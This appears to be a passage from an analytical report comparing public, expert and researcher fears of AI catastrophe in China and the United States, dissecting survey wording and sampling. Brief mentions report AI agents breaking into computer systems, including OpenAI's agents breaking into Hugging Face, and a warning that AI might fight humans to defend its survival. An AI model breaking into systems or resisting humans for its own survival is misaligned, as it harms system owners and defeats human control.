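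In China, computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity researcher, warned that AI systems might fight humans if they came to defend a right to survive. A Chinese technical committee that writes security standards told companies to be cautious with any model that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. In the United States, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate committee that highly autonomous systems could make catastrophic mistakes if left unchecked. Congressman Don Beyer said that even a one-in-1,000 chance of the end of humanity was too large to ignore.

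Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for "artificial general intelligence", then for related terms they found in the results, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They gave priority to officials and to academics at leading institutions that advise the government. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version. Their American search was similar, but focused on policymakers and on statements made to government bodies, such as testimony to Congress. The American list therefore includes testimony by Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal.

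This method can show that some prominent people in a country hold a view, but not how common the view is. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so a scientist who dismissed the risk of extinction would not have appeared on either list. If 2% of leading researchers in one country and 60% in the other expected a catastrophe, the same search could still fill a page with alarming quotations from each. Wasil and Durgin say that they weren't trying to describe the debate over how likely extreme risks are. They also call their method subjective, and describe the Chinese scholars who have raised existential risk as an "influential minority".

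Statements by leaders show that respected Chinese scientists have publicly warned of AI catastrophe, so they count against explanations of Chinese optimism that rely on a lack of warnings. But these statements aren't evidence of what the public thinks either.

### Unease since 2024

The clearest signs of growing worry among ordinary Chinese people concern jobs. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* traces much of the change in official thinking to a dispute in Wuhan, where the technology company Baidu began rolling out driverless taxis in 2024. In late June a local taxi company published a letter complaining about falling incomes. Most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, but the part that spread online accused technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. About two weeks later a Baidu taxi hit a pedestrian. He was jaywalking and wasn't seriously hurt,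 but the argument about stolen rice bowls became one of the top subjects on Chinese social media.

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, also heard that drivers had organised a kind of strike, repeatedly ordering driverless taxis and cancelling at the last minute until the system stopped working. He found no record of this, and it may be a rumour. But several influential members of China's AI policy community told him independently that the dispute had made officials take job losses, and public fear of them, more seriously.

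Official documents also became more direct about AI's effect on jobs. In 2024, the first version of China's AI safety framework said only vaguely that AI was transforming "traditional views on employment". The second, in September 2025, predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised measures to deal with AI's effects on employment, and an arbitrator in Beijing ruled that a company couldn't lawfully dismiss a worker just because AI could now do the job. Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, called for keeping "technological anxiety" under control.

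Officials wouldn't try to calm a public that wasn't anxious, but none of this measures how many people are worried. Sheehan describes his account of the mood as largely impressionistic. He also ran small exercises in which Chinese policy experts ranked AI's effect on jobs much higher in 2026 than in 2024, but the participants were about a dozen experts, not a sample of the public. In the Chinese survey that Wei cites, by contrast, the share worried about AI taking jobs fell sharply. Perhaps the worry is concentrated among groups such as taxi drivers and young graduates, or the survey missed a more recent rise.

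Even if Chinese anxiety about jobs is growing quickly, people who believe the Chinese public fears AI less can reply that this anxiety isn't fear of catastrophe. A taxi driver could expect to lose his job to driverless cars within five years and never have thought about extinction. The cars that replace him would be doing what their makers intended. To fear losing control of AI, he would have to believe that its makers might be unable to make it do what they want.

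Fear of job losses probably also explains some of Americans' worry about AI. In Pew's survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited, and 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup's figures on worry could include the same fear, so the gap between the two publics in general worry may be larger or smaller than the gap in fear of extinction.

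## What the two publics say when asked about extinction

The direct way to find out how many people expect AI to kill everyone is to ask similar samples in both countries the same carefully translated question about extinction. Two projects have done part of this. In one, researchers put American questions about extinction to students at two universities in Beijing. In the other, pollsters put identical questions about AI to about 1,000 people in each country, but these are about risk to the country and don't mention extinction.

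### A thousand students in Beijing

In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. They recruited through each university's "Treehole", an online platform that only current students can use. Each participant received a random payment of 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80) through the messaging app WeChat. Tying the payment to a WeChat account prevented repeat responses and kept out bots, and Corvino and Li used internet addresses to exclude outsiders.

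About 60% of the respondents were men. Neither university publishes its gender ratio, but Corvino and Li had estimated from departmental announcements and blog posts that it was roughly 60 to 40, so they didn't weight the results. The similar gender ratio doesn't rule out other differences between the respondents and the student body. For instance, students who enjoy thinking about AI may have been more likely to take a survey about it.

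Corvino and Li warn that their results from students in China don't extend to the Chinese public, just as a poll of Harvard and MIT students wouldn't represent American opinion. They chose the students in China because many will have influential careers and because they are probably among the best-informed people in the country on how AI might affect society.

Most of the questions came from American polls, especially one by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Some wording could not be translated literally into Chinese. "Transformative AI", meaning future systems that would change society profoundly, became "frontier AI", which could suggest today's best systems. But neither term appears in the nine questions as Corvino and Li print them in English, so this substitution may not have affected the answers much.

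Among the students, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm and 7% disagreed. Asked whether AI could pose a threat to the human race, 17.3% agreed, 63.7% disagreed and 19.0% were neutral or uncertain. On their own, these figures support the view that people in China fear AI less, but the comparison with the American polls is less clear.

### The same items in American polls

The American figures in the table come from two polls in April 2023. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,000 adult citizens from its online panel. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults recruited online, then used a statistical model to estimate the views of each population group and weighted those estimates by the group's share of the population.

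| Item | Students, 2024 | US adults, 2023 | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 48% (Rethink Priorities) | Students agreed with a statement, Americans chose from a scale running from harm to good |
| Worried about AI in daily life | 31% | 28% (Rethink Priorities) | Only students had a neutral answer |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% | 67% (Rethink Priorities) | "Agree" compared with "moderately likely" or more |
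| AI threatens the human race | 17% | 44% (YouGov) | "Threat" compared with "end" |
| AI's place among causes of extinction | Last | Last (Rethink Priorities) | "Misaligned AI" compared with AI |

The gap on the threat to the human race is large, at 27 points. Corvino and Li say their question closely follows YouGov's, but YouGov asked how likely AI was to end the human race, while they asked students whether AI "could eventually pose a threat" to it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably agree that AI poses a threat without calling extinction likely. The weaker wording should therefore have drawn more agreement from the students, which makes their 17% look even lower.

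Another mismatch could have the opposite effect. The students' question begins "How worried are you", but Corvino and Li report the answers as agreement and disagreement. A student who thought AI might well threaten humanity, but wasn't worried about it, could have been counted as either agreeing or disagreeing. If many of the 64% who disagreed meant only that they weren't worried, the survey understates how many see AI as a threat.

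Even if all the students who were neutral or uncertain leaned towards seeing a threat, the total would be 36%, still below 44%.

Age can't explain the gap either. In YouGov's poll, 60% of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Concern was also higher among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often (63%) than among those who never did (37%). Students at Tsinghua and Peking University are young and probably use AI a lot, so similar Americans are likely to be more worried than the average American adult, and comparing the students with them would widen the gap.

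Timing is a more plausible explanation for the 27-point difference, but still an unlikely one. The American polls took place weeks after an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. The students answered a year later, when the letter was no longer news. But American concern fell only slightly in the months after the letter. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov put the same question to 1,989 adults that November, 43% were.

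### Everyday worry

The students reported at least as much daily worry about AI as Americans did. Among the students, 31% reported concern about AI's effects on their lives, 49% were "somewhat or not at all" worried, and 20% were neutral or uncertain. Rethink Priorities estimated that 28% of American adults worried a fair amount or more, and 72% only a little or not at all.

The American percentages add up to 100 without a neutral group, so a fair comparison has to account for the neutral students. Excluding them leaves 39% of the rest worried. Counting them all as unworried makes the worried share 31%, and counting them all as worried makes it 51%. Even the lowest of these figures is above the American one. The students' worried share might be higher still, because Corvino and Li count those who were "somewhat" worried as unworried.

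The wording differs slightly, although Corvino and Li describe it as exact. Rethink Priorities asked about worry over the "negative effects" of AI on people's lives and on society more broadly. The students' version, as printed, covers "the effects AI could have on your life broadly". Leaving out "negative" probably makes little difference, since few people worry about good effects. Leaving out society should, if anything, lower the level of worry reported, because some people fear for the country but not for themselves. The students' age is not an obvious explanation either, since Rethink Priorities found that worry varied relatively little between demographic groups in the United States.

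The best evidence in the student survey that the two publics are about equally afraid probably isn't evidence about extinction. In Rethink Priorities' American data, worry correlated most strongly with a general expectation that AI would do more harm than good, less strongly with expecting extinction, and less strongly still with expecting AI to surpass human intelligence. Rethink Priorities suggests that people find job losses and similar harms easier to picture than the end of humanity, and may dwell on them more because they could adapt to them. Students a year or two away from looking for work have an obvious reason to think about AI and jobs.

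So the same students can be somewhat more worried than Americans about AI in their own lives but much less likely to think it threatens humanity. A survey that included only one of these questions would have supported one side of the argument or the other, depending on the question.

### Last among causes of extinction

Corvino and Li also asked students to rank the most likely causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. It received the fewest first-place votes and the lowest total across all the rankings. Americans gave a similar answer. When Rethink Priorities asked them to pick the single most likely cause, 42% chose nuclear war, 27% climate change, 9% an asteroid, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI.

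Two groups can both rank AI as the least likely cause of extinction while giving it very different odds, so a shared ranking doesn't show equal fear. Suppose one group thinks there is a 1% chance that AI causes extinction and a 3% chance for each other cause, while another group thinks the chances are 20% and 30%. The second group has far more reason to want AI development stopped.

AI ranked higher in a YouGov survey that used a longer list, with nine possible causes of extinction, and let people rate each one separately. It came fifth by concern, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), and ahead of an act of God, an asteroid, a global inability to have children and an alien invasion. It came third from last by likelihood.

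The word "misaligned" also narrows the students' answer. A student who expects a terrorist to use AI to design a lethal virus would presumably have chosen pandemics, so the ranking shows only that few students put loss of control ahead of the alternatives.

Students did rank existential risk high on a different question, which asked them to rank AI's risks by how much they were concerned about each. Surveillance or loss of privacy received the most first-place votes, with 27%. Existential risk received the next most, ahead of misinformation, wealth inequality, political tension, bias and the welfare of AI systems. When all the rankings were combined, misinformation moved to second and existential risk came third. Corvino and Li don't report existential risk's share of first-place votes, but if students chose only among these seven risks, it must have been at least 12%, because it was the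 largest of the six shares that made up the remaining 73%.

The two rankings are compatible. In one, students imagine that humanity has died out and choose the cause, while in the other they imagine AI doing harm and choose the worst kind. A student who gave nuclear war a 5% chance of ending humanity and AI a 1% chance would put AI low on the list of causes, but could still consider extinction the most serious harm AI might do.

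The high ranking of existential risk weakens one explanation of Chinese calm, that people there have never come across the idea. At these two universities, a noticeable minority of students ranked extinction above six more familiar dangers. But every student had to rank something first, including those who expected no harm from AI, so the ranking can't show how afraid they were.

Some of the gap may come from different beliefs about whether AI will surpass human intelligence, a starting premise of many arguments that people will lose control of it. Half the students agreed that AI would become more intelligent than people, and 33% disagreed. Rethink Priorities estimated that 67% of Americans thought this at least moderately likely, and only 15% thought it not at all likely. Tsinghua is the more scientific of the two universities, and its students said they were more familiar with AI, but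 they believed this less than students at Peking University did. If familiarity is the reason, it has a different effect in the United States, where frequent users of AI are more concerned about extinction than other people. The reason may instead be that engineering students are sceptical of any large claim about a technology they study.

### How many Americans expect extinction

The American side of the comparison is uncertain. In the same month of 2023, the share of Americans who appeared to fear extinction from AI ranged from 4% to 46%, depending on the question. Rethink Priorities estimated that 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction, while 9% considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50 years. YouGov set no time limit and found that 44% thought extinction from AI at least somewhat likely and 46% were concerned about it.

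YouGov's 44% is a better match for the students' 17% than Rethink Priorities' 22% is, because the students' question had no time limit ("eventually"). By that comparison, Americans are more than twice as likely to see the danger, whereas the 22% would make the two groups nearly equal. The time limit may not be the only reason that Rethink Priorities got lower numbers, though. It also offered the answer "only slightly likely", which suits someone who takes the risk seriously but puts it at a few per cent, and the 22% excludes people who chose that answer.

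YouGov's figures may also be too high. Before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race ending, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 46% were concerned about AI ending it. These answers are inconsistent as statements about probability, because extinction by AI can't be more likely than extinction overall. YouGov's explanation is that naming a specific cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned.

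Some respondents also seem to worry about whatever a pollster mentions. A quarter of Americans told YouGov that an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes listed. The 44% for AI presumably includes some of these people. Perhaps the fairest reading is that AI alarmed Americans more than aliens and asteroids did, but much less than nuclear weapons, which 70% thought likely to end humanity.

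Question order made hardly any difference. In the large poll of 3 April, the extinction question came just after one that quoted the open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics complained that this would frighten people. For the smaller poll a few days later, YouGov moved the question about a pause to after the one on extinction and let people answer that AI couldn't possibly end the human race, which 10% did. In both polls, 46% were concerned.

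Rethink Priorities raises a different objection, that "concerned" is ambiguous. People may use it to mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they are anxious about it. Almost everyone could be concerned in the sense that extinction would be terrible, without expecting it to happen. Rethink Priorities therefore asked about likelihood and everyday worry separately.

Rethink Priorities also checked whether Americans might be understating their fear to avoid seeming unhinged, or overstating it to avoid seeming naive. It asked respondents to guess what share of the population thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, on the theory that people are more honest about others than about themselves. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with 9% who gave that answer for themselves. Americans may have understated their fear slightly,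 or they may be poor at guessing what others think. Corvino and Li did not ask the students a similar question, so the students' answers can't be checked this way.

American fear has probably grown since then. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, compared with YouGov's 46%. But a "threat to survival" is easier to be concerned about than an "end", so part of the rise comes from the change in wording, and the polls don't show how much.

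Comparing the students' 17% with the American figures from 2026 would also be a mistake. The students answered in April 2024, before AI agents had broken into any computer systems, and their views may have changed since then as much as Americans' have.

### The Munich Security Index

A regular survey avoids several of these problems because it uses the same questions in both countries at the same time. For the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026*, the consultancy Kekst CNC surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries, including China and the United States, between 5 and 25 November 2025. Respondents came from online panels, with quotas for gender, age, place of residence, education and income. They rated 32 risks to their country, including "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence", but did not rate the risk posed by their own country.

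For each risk there were five questions:

- how great a risk it poses to the country, from 0 to 10
- when it is likely to happen or become a major risk, from "now or in the next few months" to "never"
- how prepared the country is, from 0 to 10
- whether the risk will increase or decrease over the next year
- how bad the damage would be, from 0 to 10

Kekst CNC converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more dangerous, so a country that respondents consider well prepared gets a low score on the preparedness question. It then averages the answers to each question, adds the five averages and doubles the total to get a score between 0 and 100. For example, averages of 5, 5, 4.5, 6 and 6 add up to 26.5, which doubles to a score of 53.

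| Robots and AI, November 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Index score | 53 | 23 |
| Change since November 2024 | +6 | −11 |
| Expect it to be a major risk within five years | 54% | 27% |
| Think the country is unprepared | 26% | 12% |
| Average score for all risks | 53 | 23 |

The same label covers fears of factory robots taking jobs, foreign armies using armed drones and AI escaping human control. Asking about a risk to "your country" also probably makes respondents think of national problems such as unemployment rather than the fate of humanity. The score therefore measures general alarm about AI and robots, and fear of extinction may be only a small part of that.

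With that caveat, the 30-point gap supports the view that people in China fear AI less. It also helps test whether this is because they trust their government. If Chinese respondents thought AI was as dangerous as Americans do but trusted the state to deal with it, the gap should appear mainly in the question on preparedness. That question is worth at most 20 of the 100 points, so at least 10 points of the gap must come from the other questions. In practice it would be more, because no country's average answer is the most extreme one. Trust in the government could still lower the other answers indirectly, for instance if people expect officials to limit the damage.

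The gap has also grown quickly. Subtracting the changes in the table from the scores gives November 2024 scores of 47 for the United States and 34 for China, a difference of only 13 points. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2025* (2025) used a 0-to-10 answer scale for whether each risk would increase, while the later edition used five options. This change may have shifted the scores a little, but it applied in both countries, so it can't easily explain why their scores moved in opposite directions.

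Most of the fall in China's AI score has little to do with AI. Chinese scores for all the risks, from trade wars to food shortages, fell by about 9 points on average, and AI's fell by 11, only slightly more. A general change in mood, or in who joined the panel, would produce this pattern. In the United States the average score rose by about 3 points and AI's rose by 6, so Americans may have become somewhat more alarmed about AI in particular.

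The bottom row of the table shows that in each country, AI's score is about the same as the average for all risks. Chinese respondents rate AI 30 points lower than Americans do, but they also rate the typical risk 30 points lower. The United States, the danger that worries Chinese respondents most, scores only 38. Relative to other risks, the two publics seem about equally worried about AI.

The answers about timing are evidence against the idea that people in China choose low numbers on any scale. If they did, the real gap in fear could be small. But the timing question offers dates, not degrees of worry, so a habit of avoiding high numbers shouldn't stop anyone from choosing "in the next five years". Only half as many Chinese respondents as Americans expected AI to become a major risk by then. No more than 38% of Chinese respondents considered any single risk imminent, while 71% of Americans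 gave that answer for at least one. It seems more likely that Chinese respondents feel safe in general, or prefer to tell pollsters that they do. The Munich Security Conference urges caution with its Chinese results because of this second possibility.

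## What AI researchers and policy experts in each country say

AI researchers understand the technology better than the public does, so their views on extinction may be better informed. But the two largest recent surveys of AI researchers pool people from many countries, and neither reports its headline result separately for the United States and China. One of them does compare researchers who studied in Asia with the rest, and the difference is the reverse of the one in public polls.

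### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *FAQ* describes the 2023 round. The project wrote individually to about 20,000 people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, which was everyone whose contact details it could find. The invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents received about $50, and 2,778 researchers took part, 15% of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their answers.

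AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. In the general version, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version counts only cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third covers only the next 100 years. All respondents also estimated the probability that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad" for humanity, with extinction as the example.

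Each of these questions covers both extinction and outcomes that people could survive. AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the probability applies to literal extinction, but suspects the fraction is low, partly because some respondents wrote in other dangers.

| Survey | Respondents | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5%, 5% and 10%, depending on the question |
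| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% on three questions, 10% on one |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% on the general version |

The 10% median in 2023 came from one of the two narrower versions of the extinction question, while the median for the general version was 5%. A narrower outcome can't be more likely than a general one that includes it. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the change of wording doubled the median. Another survey of researchers found a median of only 2% on a similar question, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022).

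AI Impacts published its latest survey results, from December 2024, in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (about 10%), then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

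In 2023, the median answer to the general version of the question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In 2024, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Newspapers can therefore correctly report two quite different numbers from the same survey.

Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, or average, is 15.6%, and most of it comes from the 60% answer. No answer can be below zero, so one pessimist can raise the mean much more than one optimist can lower it. The median shows what a typical researcher thinks, but the mean is more useful to someone who wants to give every estimate some weight, including the most alarming ones.

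The real answers are spread about as widely as the invented ones. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of researchers in the December 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That overstates the disagreement a little, since three quarters gave a figure higher than most people would accept for an ordinary danger, but a single figure for either country would still hide a lot of disagreement.

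The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 also makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. Researchers became more worried, but probably not twice as worried. People who estimate a probability tend to pick round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few people change their minds. In 2024, across all three versions, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred researchers had answered below 10% instead, the median would have been below 10%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between a third and a half of respondents gave 10% or more, depending on the question.

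### Who doesn't answer

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 didn't take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate how worried the field is. Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked people at a Harvard event on the subject a close copy of the general version of the question. Their median answer before the event started was between 40% and 60%.

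AI Impacts has good evidence against the objection that researchers worried about AI were more likely to complete its 2023 survey. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 5%, the same as for all respondents. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey because of a long-standing fear of AI. Few unconcerned researchers can have quit when they reached the alarming questions, since 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey.

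This reply is somewhat weaker for the 2024 survey, because participation fell from 15% to 10%. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find researchers to survey. Many of the most prominent of these companies are American, so the gap may especially affect the American part of the sample.

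Interviews with company researchers can't fill that gap. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed 22 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and had released 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania covered them in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of the companies, put the chance of extinction at about a half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and 10% was the median answer in the AI Impacts survey. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

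### Researchers who studied in Asia

In 2023 AI Impacts compared researchers' answers by where they had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than respondents overall, and they expected machines to match people at every task sooner. The median was at least 5% in all the regions AI Impacts mentions (the United States, Europe and Asia).

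Researchers who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely to take part as the average person invited. If they made up 40% of the people invited, they would make up about 34% of the respondents, and the survey would give their views slightly too little weight. AI Impacts therefore thinks a representative sample would have been a little more worried.

The Asian group's higher median counts against one explanation of the public polls, which is that something most people in China grow up with, such as trust in the state or memories of rapid growth, makes everyone there less afraid of AI. If that were true, researchers from China should also be less worried than their American colleagues, and if they made up a large share of the Asian group, their answers should have lowered its median.

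However, "Asia" is a poor stand-in for China. It also includes India, Japan and South Korea, and AI Impacts' account gives neither the number of respondents from China nor a Chinese median. Chinese researchers could be the least worried in the group, and the published results wouldn't show it. The category is also based on where people studied, not where they live. Someone with a first degree from Tsinghua who now works in California counts as Asian-educated, even though she reads American news and hears American colleagues discuss extinction. The survey also included only people who had published at international venues, which excludes Chinese engineers who build products for the domestic market and don't write papers.

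The Asian-educated researchers' greater worry may come partly from expecting human-level machines sooner, which gives them less reason to assume that somebody will have made the machines safe by then. Students at Tsinghua and Peking University were less likely than American adults to expect AI to surpass human intelligence, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity. In both comparisons, the group with higher expectations of AI was more worried.

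### The study in which 3% named existential risk

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the result most often contrasted with the AI Impacts surveys. Between June and July 2024, the team at University College London asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk.

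The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a preprint site and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Its stated response rate of 7.6% seems to include everyone who started the survey. The rate for those who finished is about 5%, compared with 14% for AI Impacts in 2023. The team also did not pay respondents, so people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer.

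The 3,718 people who answered the question about their main worry gave a wide range of replies.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligence | 2.0% |
| AI being unsafe, without details | 1.6% |
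| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. They classed "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as existential risk, but classed a worry about high-stakes decisions by AI that may not share our interests as alignment and control. The bottom five rows all concern loss of control or its consequences, and together they total 12%. Since one answer could go into as many as three categories, the share of people with these worries is probably somewhat lower. That is still a minority, but it is in the same range as the share for malicious use, the largest category. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the main coder acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The coder came away from a summer of reading with the impression that researchers' worries are much more immediate than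 talk of extinction suggests.

The survey is better suited than the AI Impacts series to comparing countries because it asked respondents where they work. Of the 3,765 who answered that question, 25% worked in the United States and 8% in China, or roughly 940 and 300 people. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report the two groups' worries separately in their paper. They did compare researchers in Britain with the rest and found no substantial differences on any major issue.

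Separating the results for the United States and China would reveal little about concern over extinction. If 3.4% of the researchers in China named existential risk, that would be about ten people. By the formula for comparing two samples, the gap between the countries would need to be more than about 2.4 points to be distinguishable from chance, so the Chinese share would have to be below 1% or close to 6%. The survey was also available only in English, so it would have missed researchers in China who don't read English comfortably.

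### Two questions and two pictures

The 3% and the 10% are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI ends or permanently disempowers humanity, perhaps in 40 years, and be certain that fake videos are already distorting elections. If a survey asks what worries her most, she may well write "misinformation". If every researcher were like her, nobody in the London study would name existential risk, and the median in the AI Impacts survey would be 10%.

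The two questions also differ in how much they prompt respondents. The AI Impacts question mentions extinction and asks for a number, so even respondents who have never considered the risk have to give one. The London question mentions no danger, so existential risk appears in the answers only if respondents already have it in mind. YouGov found that naming a cause of extinction makes Americans more likely to say they are concerned, and the same may be true of researchers. Open questions have the opposite problem, because people leave out dangers they would consider serious if reminded of them.

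Other results also suggest that many researchers hold both views. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought human-level machines were more likely to turn out well than badly, but according to AI Impacts, nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts also listed eleven worrying scenarios for the next 30 years, and at least a third of respondents thought each one deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the London study, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, but like members of the public who hold this view, they may still fear catastrophe.

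Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 survey in which the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online. About 64% thought it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But most saw the main dangers in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about nine points, which doesn't account for any bias from who chose to take part.

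Beyond disputing the numbers, O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, when knowing how to build a system gives little insight into how it will change the world. In their view, asking for a probability hides uncertainty and leaves no room for people who think about risk in other terms. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also suggests that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarmism.

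In reply, AI Impacts points out that half of its respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. It agrees that the forecasts aren't reliable but thinks they are worth having, because people used to claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and even rough guesses refute that. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not they write it down.

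That seems a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't make the answers reliable. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same odds for 2098. The two outcomes are not identical, but it is hard to see why the second should take 56 years longer, and the survey's designers aren't sure either.

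The format of the question can change estimates of extinction risk even more. In a 2023 study that AI Impacts discusses, people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than under the usual format. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that nobody seems to have repeated the result. The first point is a persuasive argument against typing errors, but it is less persuasive for people who have no settled probability in mind and are influenced by the answer format.

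If researchers in both countries answered the same question in the same format, a higher median in one would still suggest more worry there, even if neither median was a sensible estimate of the danger. The comparison would fail only if the format affected the two groups differently.

### What Chinese policy advisers rank highest

Researchers don't negotiate treaties, and their governments may take advice from other people. The most direct evidence on these advisers comes from Sheehan, who asked roughly a dozen influential members of China's AI policy community to rank seven risks by how much each concerned them over the coming decade. The participants inform government regulation and company policy. Sheehan ran versions of this exercise in early 2024 and early 2026.

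In 2024 the group ranked AI's effect on jobs sixth. In 2026 jobs came second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of everything else. Catastrophic risk was also on the list, so it ranked third at best in 2026. Jobs must also have overtaken it since 2024, unless it was already last that year. A ranking shows only relative concern, so the advisers may still have become more afraid of catastrophe over those two years.

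Sheehan calls the exercises "very unscientific". The samples are tiny, the people who attend may not be typical of Chinese policymakers, and the rankings may not reflect participants' deeply held beliefs. An adviser who thinks the party leadership is worried about unemployment has a reason to rank it high in front of colleagues, whatever he privately fears. If different people came in 2024 and 2026, that alone could explain part of the change. Sheehan still takes the result seriously because it matches what he sees in official documents and hears in conversation. That match makes the result more credible on jobs than on catastrophe.

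Chinese advisers are not the only group to rank catastrophe low. The Beijing students' combined rankings also put misinformation above existential risk. In the London study, where a quarter of those who gave a country worked in the United States, misinformation drew more than twice as many answers as existential risk. Researchers would need to give the same list to a similar group in Washington to show that Chinese advisers care less about catastrophe than American ones.

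The closest American counterpart is probably a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes how the survey asked people responsible for national security to weigh AI's risks, including losing control of advanced systems, against the strategic need to deploy it. Both the question and the respondents' profession differ from those in the Chinese survey. Security officials spend their careers on threats, while the Chinese group works on regulation, where jobs and misinformation come up regularly.

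If Sheehan's ranking is roughly right, the people advising Chinese negotiators in talks on a halt trigger would have more pressing worries than catastrophe. An agreement would still be possible, since governments often guard against dangers that aren't their top concern, and prominent Chinese scientists have warned publicly about loss of control. The ranking could also change quickly, as it did for jobs after the dispute over driverless taxis in Wuhan. Sheehan ran the second exercise months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

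## What is known about fear of AI weapons and misuse

Negotiators could also base an agreement on dangers narrower than extinction, such as AI weapons. But "fear of AI weapons" can mean fear of at least three things: machines that choose whom to kill without human input, terrorists who use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and the other country's military AI.

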